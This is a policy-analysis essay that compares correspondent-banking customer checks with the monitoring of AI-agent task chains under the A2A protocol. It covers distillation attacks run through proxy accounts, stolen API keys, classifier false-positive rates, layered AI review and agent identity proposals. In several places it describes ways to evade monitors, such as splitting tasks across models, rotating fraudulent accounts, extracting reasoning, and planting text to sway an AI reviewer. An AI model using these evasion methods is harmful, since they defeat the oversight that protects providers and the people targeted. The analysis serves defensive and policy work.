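Suppose a sales manager at the furniture maker in Accra wants to sell beds to hotels. She asks the company's AI agent for the names and work email addresses of the purchasing managers at 40 hotels in West Africa. That agent passes the job to a market-research vendor's agent. The vendor's agent plans the research and hands the contact search to the receiving agent, which belongs to a small data firm. The data firm has no language model of its own, so its agent sends each step to a model provider, a company that runs large models and charges other firms to use them.

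| Step | Whom the login identifies | What the recipient learns | What goes no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager to company's agent | The sales manager | Her job, her request and her reason for it | Her name and her reason |
| Company's agent to vendor's agent | The furniture maker | Which contacts the company wants | The furniture maker's name |
| Vendor's agent to receiving agent | The vendor | The 40 hotels and the details to find | The vendor's name |
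| Receiving agent to model provider | The data firm | The prompts, and the tools the agent can use | |

All four logins are genuine, and nobody in the chain has lied. Each firm passes on only what the next one needs to do the work, so the model provider sees a data firm looking for 40 email addresses and does not know that the vendor or the furniture maker is involved.

Suppose a fraudster hires the same vendor because he wants to send the 40 purchasing managers fake invoices. The data firm could receive the same task, word for word. Only the vendor could have checked whether this customer sells anything to hotels.

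### What the A2A standard identifies

Agents can exchange tasks in any format their owners agree on. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard for exchanges between agents from different companies. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists Google, Microsoft and SAP among its supporters. specification.website's *A2A Agent Cards* dates version 1.0 to March 2026. A connector released on 2 November still uses that version, according to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

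The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that accepts tasks to make an agent card available. The card is a small file with the agent's name, skills and web address. It can also list the kinds of login the agent accepts. The vendor can read the data firm's card before it sends anything. A task request has no field for the caller's card, so the data firm doesn't get comparable information about the vendor.

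A firm may choose to sign its card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. If the vendor knows that the key belongs to the data firm, it knows whose card it is reading. The signature does not show that the description is accurate or that the firm is honest, and the data firm learns nothing about the vendor from it.

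The data firm identifies the caller by its login. It must authenticate every request, for instance by checking a secret key that the vendor obtained beforehand, outside the protocol. A successful check shows that the sender has the vendor's key, but the sender may not be the vendor. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes criminals who stole companies' AI access keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and during that time the login identified the company they had stolen it from.

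No standard field in an A2A message identifies the upstream principal. A message has an ID, its content, a role and a few optional fields, some of which link it to earlier tasks. The role is "user" for everything the caller sends, even if the caller is a program acting for another program. The project's guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, and a later version, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, both confirm that messages carry no user or client identity.

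A login can identify a person if the receiving agent accepts tokens for individual users. In the example, the sales manager would have to approve access for a data firm she has never heard of, so such tokens are probably more practical within one company.

The data firm could also require the name of the upstream principal. A2A lets an agent declare an extension, an addition to the standard format, and reject callers that do not support it. An extension could put the furniture maker's name in every task, but the data firm would have to trust the vendor to give the right name. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft that is not part of A2A, proposes applying existing login standards to agents that call other agents.

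The data firm's agent can also pause the task and ask a question, such as who will use the addresses. The vendor's agent can answer or pass the question to the furniture maker's agent. The specification describes a similar chain for permissions, in which each agent passes the request back to the one that called it. Asking a question this way is the closest A2A comes to a bank's request for information, and it could take seconds instead of weeks. But an agent can write a plausible answer to almost any question, and A2A has no way to check whether the answer is true.

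### What the receiving agent and the model provider can observe

The data firm and the model provider see different parts of the traffic. The table lists six signals, each with its nearest equivalent in payment monitoring.

| Signal | Data firm | Model provider | Nearest payment equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task content | The vendor's whole request | Every prompt and reply | The note to the recipient |
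| Tools requested | The skills the vendor asks for | The tools the model can call, and each call | The type of transaction |
| Volume | Tasks per client | Prompts per account | Number and value of payments |
| Timing | When each client sends tasks | Whether accounts are active in step with one another | A sudden rise, or money passing straight through |
| Targets | The 40 hotels | The hotels, if the prompts name them | Recipients and their countries |
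| Similarity across accounts | Among its own clients | Among all its accounts | One party's payments through several respondents |

The data firm can keep an expected-activity profile of the vendor, much as the New York bank does for the Ghanaian bank. If the vendor usually sends 300 contact searches a month, mostly for hotels and shops, one more search for 40 hotels would fit the profile, but a sudden 6,000 searches for finance staff at hospitals would not.

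An agent's tools can reveal more about a task than the request does. An agent that can only search the web can find the addresses, while one that can also send email could contact everyone on the list. If the vendor's next task is to send all 40 managers an invoice, the data firm has much better evidence of what the addresses were for.

A task's content and targets are harder to judge than they look. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean hacking group that used Google's Gemini model to research security and defence companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. The group was preparing to pose as recruiters, but a real recruiter would look up the same things. Google wrote that this activity makes it harder to distinguish routine professional research from malicious reconnaissance.

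The user's explanation is also weak evidence. A Chinese hacking group told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool, while it was planning tests against specific American targets. In Anthropic's experience, an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do work that once took a well-funded team.

The provider also sees how an account connects and pays, including its internet addresses and payment cards. These details concern the account holder, so in the hotel example they would lead the provider only to the data firm.

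The data firm sees less traffic than the provider, but it knows the vendor and can question it. The provider can notice the same unusual task arriving from 30 different data firms, but it can question or cut off only those firms, and each may have thousands of honest clients.

### Anthropic's copying case

The most detailed public example of this kind of monitoring concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and replies) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

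| Lab | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and ways to avoid censored topics | Request metadata, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

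Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the labs went through proxy services, which use large networks of fraudulent accounts to resell access to Claude and other models. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach without copying anything. A limit on each account's volume would have caught few of these accounts without also catching many honest users. The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its insights with complete reasoning, and admits that such a prompt may seem benign on its own.

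Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared accounts. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

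The traffic alone showed that the accounts belonged together and that someone was collecting training data, but not who it was. Anthropic identified the actors from technical details attached to the requests and from information outside its traffic, such as staff profiles and product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

A provider can sometimes trace a task through an intermediary to the upstream principal, and in this case even to individual researchers. A correspondent bank would normally learn less from payment messages. The tracing depended on identifying details that the labs left in their requests, so a more careful customer of the same proxy service might have remained anonymous. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check them.

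The post also doesn't report how many campaigns had a source that remained unknown, or how many honest customers lost access. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to identify the people behind an operation only "where the evidence allows".

### Customers who did not know they were using Claude

By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News. One campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total for all three labs in February. The increase may reflect more copying, better detection or both.

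Some labs had also secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds that the labs presented Claude's answers as their own, and that sensitive military and government data reached Claude this way.

Someone who asked a Chinese chatbot a question could become the upstream principal of a task on Claude without knowing it. Anthropic would see her question and the fraudulent account that sent it, but would have no way to contact her. She could not have identified herself to Anthropic, because she believed she was dealing with another company.

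On 12 October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Monitoring probably accounts for only part of that fall. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. It also stopped new accounts from editing the record of a conversation with certain Claude models, which had been one way to get at Claude's written reasoning, and this change works even against distillers nobody has noticed.

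The distillers most want Claude's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full records of that reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the percentage reduction also has the same weakness as a bank's estimate of its own sensitivity.

### How often classifiers block ordinary requests

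Anthropic's defence includes a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). 许 reports that this is close to the rate for the safeguard that stops Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

If the figure is a share of legitimate requests, the classifier blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. That can still be a nuisance for agents, which may send the model dozens of requests to complete one task. At a rate of 0.1%, a legitimate task of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one block if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most customers would see fewer blocks and a few would see many more.

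The base rate matters here as much as it does in banking. If one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 95% of them, a million requests would produce 95 correct blocks and up to 1,000 wrong ones, so as many as 91% of the blocks could be false alarms. Anthropic has not published the base rate, so the real share of false alarms could be much lower.

Honest customers bear some of the cost of these errors. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but Radar Digital points out that a customer can pay for a legitimate request and get no answer. 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers' paid traffic.

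These rates apply only to detecting attempts to extract reasoning. Such an attempt usually has to ask for the reasoning in some form, which gives the classifier something to look for. 许 mentions requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, for example. A request for 40 hotel managers' email addresses has no such feature. The fraudster and the sales manager want the same output, so a classifier strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the sales manager.

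### What Google learned from outside the prompts

Google found a similar copying campaign against Gemini, with more than 100,000 prompts. One instruction was to write the reasoning in the user's language, and the range of questions suggested that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. The group attributed copying attempts in general to private companies and researchers worldwide, but did not name anyone behind this campaign. A provider can evidently limit the harm from a task without knowing who sent it.

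Google relied more on outside evidence in its hacking cases. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The search was similar to the hotel task, and the phishing made its purpose clear. A provider that couldn't see email attacks might never have connected the search to the phishing.

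Google also found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that sends Gemini a fixed prompt and gets program code back. Google judged that the prompt was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. Based on how the samples changed over time and the fact that a single user had uploaded them to a virus-scanning site, Google suspects that one person or a small group wrote the malware. The clues to the upstream principal again came from outside the prompt.

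Someone can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. A classifier or human reviewer that sees only one request at a time is not well placed to recognise the harm. A2A lets tasks from the same conversation share an identifier, which helps a receiving agent somewhat, but the identifier is optional and groups only the tasks that reach that agent.

The parts of a task may not reach the same provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, and that their activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider then has the same problem as the banks of Alder, Birch and Cedar. Anthropic has started to share technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities but, as with the alerts that banks exchange, one of the participants has to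 notice the operation first.

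## Where the comparison with banking holds and where it fails

Researchers proposed bank-style checks for AI before agents routinely passed tasks to one another, and they had in mind the checks a bank makes on its own customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power to identify their largest AI customers. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

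The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing exceeded a threshold, set near the amount used for models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A cloud company would verify these customers' registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing was for, and report those who fitted a government description of high risk. Without reading customers' data, it would count chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and look for use that did not fit the stated purpose. For example, a customer might say it was running a finished model when its usage suggested it was training a new one.

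Egan and Heim also drew on banking's failures. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim warned that AI developers might split up their training in the same way.

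Later papers extended the comparison. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding watchlist checks and usage logs tied to each user's identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses how a bank could check the credentials of an AI agent that acts through its own legal entity, and notes that the infrastructure for this does not yet exist.

Egan and Heim's proposal leaves out the everyday use of finished models, which includes agents' tasks. A customer planning a $50 million training run negotiates with a sales team and can easily supply a list of directors. But an agent's search for 40 hotel managers' email addresses may cost a few cents, and the request comes through a vendor, so correspondent banking is the better comparison for such tasks.

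### What carries over

Harmful tasks are presumably rare among all tasks, as illicit payments are among all payments. No provider has published a base rate, but if it is low, most alerts will be false alarms, as in banking, because harmless tasks far outnumber harmful ones.

The partial view carries over too, since an attacker can split work among several models as a launderer splits money among correspondents.

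A receiving agent also relies on what its intermediary tells it, and some AI intermediaries are known to be unreliable. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 access points run by unofficial resellers, using questions near the limit of what each advertised model knows. Seven gave answers statistically inconsistent with the advertised model, mostly where the reseller claimed to offer an expensive version of Claude. A reseller that deceives customers about its product is a poor source of information about those customers, although these 28 access points do not represent AI intermediaries in general.

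### What the wording of a task adds

A payment message doesn't have to include the reason for the payment, but a task has to describe what the agent should do, so someone who wants an agent to write malware has to ask for it in some form.

This helps a monitor most when the output itself is dangerous, and much less when the danger depends on what someone later does with the output, as with the hotel addresses. For such tasks, the data firm is in nearly the same position as the New York bank.

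If an AI model reviews the tasks, an attacker can also include text designed to influence its verdict. A note in a payment message has no effect on a rule that compares an amount with $250,000.

### Agents with no history

A correspondent can at least read a new respondent's published accounts and look into how it is supervised. An agent may have started running only an hour ago and have no accounts or supervisor. If someone restricts it, its operator can start another one.

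Even a long record may suddenly stop being useful, because the operator can move an agent to a different model or give it new tools, and its normal pattern of work will change for an innocent reason. Banks change too, but few replace their entire business so quickly.

The data firm can avoid much of this problem by profiling the expected activity of the vendor rather than of each agent, because the vendor is likely to last longer than any of its agents. It could also start new vendors on low limits and raise the limits gradually. These limits would also restrict honest newcomers, and a patient attacker could send ordinary tasks until the limits rose, or buy an account that already had a good record.

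### Ten million tasks

Reviewing alerts is much cheaper with AI. In the banking example, each alert took a person half an hour to review and cost $40. Suppose an AI model can read a flagged task and the messages around it for ten cents.

Suppose a hypothetical provider handles ten million tasks, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 90 harmful tasks and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 0.9% of the tasks it flags are harmful.

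A second AI review then examines every flagged task. It keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones:

| Stage | Harmful tasks | Legitimate tasks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second review | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The second review costs about $1,000. If people then spend half an hour on each of the 581 remaining alerts, the work takes about 290 hours, or 3.6 hours per harmful task, compared with 63 hours per illicit payment flagged in the payment example.

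The provider misses 19 harmful tasks, ten because the monitor never flagged them and nine because the second review dismissed them. If it blocks every flagged task the second review doesn't dismiss, it stops about one legitimate task in 20,000.

Banks can also use AI to review alerts, but this helps a correspondent less because the information it needs is usually in the respondent's files.

### When both reviews make the same errors

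The 14% figure assumes that the second review rejects 95% of the monitor's false alarms. That is demanding, because the monitor has already removed the easy cases, so the 10,000 false alarms are the legitimate tasks that most resemble harmful ones.

Suppose some of them come from security researchers who test their own systems and whose requests look like an attacker's. If the two reviews use similar models with similar training, the second may flag these requests every time. It still rejects 95% of the other false alarms and keeps 81 harmful tasks:

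| Share of false alarms that the second review always repeats | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 1.5% |

More reviews of the same kind would not solve this. If the reviews' errors were independent, a third review as good as the second would leave 73 true alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of about 74%. But if all the reviews repeat the same 20% of false alarms, the third leaves 73 true alerts and about 2,020 false ones, and precision rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

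The second review cannot catch the ten harmful tasks that the monitor missed, because it receives only flagged tasks. Sending it all ten million tasks would not be a good substitute, because even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of the legitimate ones, it would produce about 100,000 false alerts.

To measure how much a second review helps, a provider should therefore test it on tasks the monitor has already flagged, because a test on ordinary tasks would greatly overstate its benefit. The provider can also give the second review information the monitor lacked, such as the vendor's past tasks or answers to questions. New information is more likely to distinguish a security researcher from an attacker than another reading of the same request.

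### Undoing a payment and undoing a task

If the New York bank later learns that the fabric invoice was false, it can ask the Turkish bank to return the $40,000. The request may come too late, but a court can sometimes freeze the recipient's account, and the amount missing is known.

Some completed tasks are easier to reverse than a payment. An agent can cancel a hotel booking or restore an earlier version of a file. Other tasks are impossible to reverse, such as giving a fraudster 40 email addresses or sending an invoice that a purchasing manager has already read and paid.

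Egan and Heim see an advantage in cloud computing because a provider can switch off access at any time, while the government cannot recall an exported chip. But switching off access affects only later use, so a lab that has copied millions of Claude's answers keeps them after Anthropic bans its accounts.

This makes it more important to check a task before the agent finishes it. Banks mostly search payments after the money has gone. An AI review that takes seconds could happen before the agent acts without much inconvenience, and the data firm could focus its reviews on the steps that are hardest to reverse. For example, it might let an agent search for addresses freely but hold any email to all 40 managers until a review had cleared it.

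### The institutions behind a respondent bank

The New York bank relies on more than its own software. The Ghanaian bank has a licence it could lose, it expects questions about its customers, and both banks work under authorities that can fine them. Agents and the firms that run them have only partial equivalents:

| In correspondent banking | For AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The respondent needs a licence and has a supervisor | Anyone can run an agent without a licence, though some model providers approve resellers |
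| Banks have an established way to question respondents | An agent can ask its caller a question, but firms have no agreed deadline or standard for the answer |
| An authority receives suspicious activity reports | No equivalent of FinCEN collects routine reports on suspicious AI customers; providers share some cases voluntarily |
| Regulators fine banks for poor monitoring | No penalty system is modelled on the banks' duty to monitor respondents; a provider can suspend a user |

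Approval by a private AI provider is the closest equivalent to a banking licence. OpenAI was due to begin screening third-party services that give users direct access to its models on 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers or other companies' products. Anthropic can warn these users, limit their use or cut them off. A company that loses one provider's approval can apply to another, whereas a bank that loses its licence must stop operating as a bank.

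Providers keep records of who sent what. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that they currently verify account identity and can trace requests, which it distinguishes from full regulatory customer checks. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google documents retention periods of 60 and 90 days. A bank's record of a payment can still help investigators years later, but by then a provider may no longer have the prompt.

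Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that the AI sector had no established bodies for policing access to cloud computing. They suggested a new unit in the US Commerce Department, rewards for whistleblowers and an international organisation like the FATF. Judging by banking's history, the rules would probably accomplish little without enforcement, and they would probably be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

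### Agent identifiers

Some proposals would give the receiving agent more information about who is behind a task. One is the agent identifier, which Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues have developed in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a marker on selected outputs, such as purchases, that shows an AI agent was involved. A unique identifier could also link the action to the agent's user, its developer and the firm that runs it.

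In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose assigning identifiers to individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that others can look up information about that instance. They think identifiers are most warranted when an agent can greatly affect the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

If the data firm's agent sends the fraudster's invoices in emails that each carry an identifier, a purchasing manager who recognises the fraud can report it, and the data firm can stop that one agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists incident response and action against particular agents among the uses of identifiers. Closing a respondent bank's account is a much cruder measure because it affects every customer whose payments go through that account.

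However, the identifier on the email belongs to the data firm's agent. It leads to the fraudster only if the vendor and the data firm each recorded whose task they were passing on. An identifier for a single session also can't supply the missing history unless it points to an operator that stays the same across sessions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. It also says that adoption is likely to be difficult, because a website that serves both agents and ordinary programs cannot easily demand identifiers that ordinary programs don't have. A fraudster might therefore present an agent as an ordinary program.

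### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way for a third party to verify an agent, the person it acts for and the permissions that person gave. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

In the hotel example, the furniture maker's login service could issue a signed credential showing that the agent acts for the company and may order contact searches. The vendor would pass the credential on with the task. The data firm would check the signature and could ask the login service whether the agent exists. South and colleagues distinguish a local identifier, which works only within one organisation's system, from a global one, which others can use from anywhere on the internet. Linking the two would let the organisation answer questions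 about its agents.

The credential would prove that the furniture maker authorised the search, but not why. A fraudster can set up a company and give an agent genuine authorisation to act for it.

Even so, the credential would give a monitor the customer's name, which tasks usually don't include. The data firm could then see that the same company had ordered hotel addresses through one vendor and invoice templates through another.

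Companies are building this kind of authorisation first for purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant authenticate an agent. The paper proposes adding a check against the organisation's own record of what the agent may do, including limits on single transactions and on the total. A merchant has reason to seek such proof because it wants to be paid, but the data firm has less reason to ask who wants 40 addresses.

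Speed should not be a serious obstacle. *How to Count AIs* proposes checking an agent's credential through a chain of certificates, much as a browser checks a website, and estimates that each check would take about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Creating trusted organisations that verify who is behind each agent before issuing its certificate is harder.

### The American proposal for cloud resellers

The closest official counterpart to correspondent banking is a US proposal about rented servers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, was concerned that foreign hackers rent American servers, sometimes through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities, and move to new servers before investigators can trace them.

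The proposal would require American cloud providers to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreign owners behind an account. They could do business only with foreign resellers whose customer identification programmes met the same standard.

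The reseller would check its own customers, as a respondent bank does, and the provider would be responsible for the reseller. The provider would have ten days to give the Commerce Department a copy of a reseller's programme on request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, or evidence of malicious activity, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. This is stricter than the FATF's advice that correspondents consider lesser measures first. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

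The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA's tracker entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as not enacted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of the department's rulemaking plans, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention it, but covers mainly trade rules.

The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. The duties concerning foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The same notice lists the 2021 order behind the other customer checks but does not mark it as revoked. The national emergency that order rests on is still in force, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled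 Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still finish a narrower rule.

The US government has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips out of Chinese companies' reach. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled technology (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In November the bureau issued its own rule, which it says will stop companies from evading export restrictions through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

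The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

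Data centre operators will now have to look more closely at who owns their customers. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, not on how the customer uses that computing. The rule would not affect a fraudster in an unrestricted country who wanted 40 email addresses.

### Privacy and access

Identity checks create personal data that someone has to protect. In June 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reported that Anthropic might ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template. An Anthropic spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. Users have criticised how long Persona, the company that carries out the checks, keeps data. The Claude Help Center's *Identity verification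 on Claude* states that Anthropic uses verification data only to confirm who someone is.

That promise covers the documents, but a verified name makes a record of prompts more revealing. A year of questions to an AI model could contain as much about someone's health and politics as a year of payments. Egan and Heim avoid this by looking only at chip-hours, which is reasonable for a training run, but a monitor that has to recognise harmful tasks needs to read at least some of the prompts.

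The access objection is that checks exclude honest people. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their accounts suspended after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check may have worked as designed and still harmed a customer who had done nothing wrong, as de-risking harms the furniture maker when a correspondent stops serving an entire country's banks.

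The cloud proposal drew similar objections early on. Commenters warned of substantial costs and lost foreign business, and some doubted that the rules would work, because skilled attackers would evade the identity checks. The Commerce Department responded by letting each provider design checks to suit its risks, offering exemptions to firms with good security practices, and dropping the idea of verifying national identification numbers. Providers would also need a procedure for legitimate customers who failed verification.

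These concessions made the checks less burdensome, but attackers can still get past them with stolen credentials or a front company. The checks might stop careless attackers and make the others spend more time and money. They are easier to justify when a single task can do more damage, so there is a stronger case for checking someone who wants an agent to probe a company's network than for checking someone who wants a list of hotels.

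It may be possible to limit what each firm learns. The vendor could verify the furniture maker, keep its documents and give the data firm only a stable code. The data firm could then build a history for that code and, if something looked wrong, ask the vendor to investigate. Fewer firms would hold the furniture maker's documents, but the data firm would have to trust the vendor's checks, as the New York bank trusts the Accra bank's.
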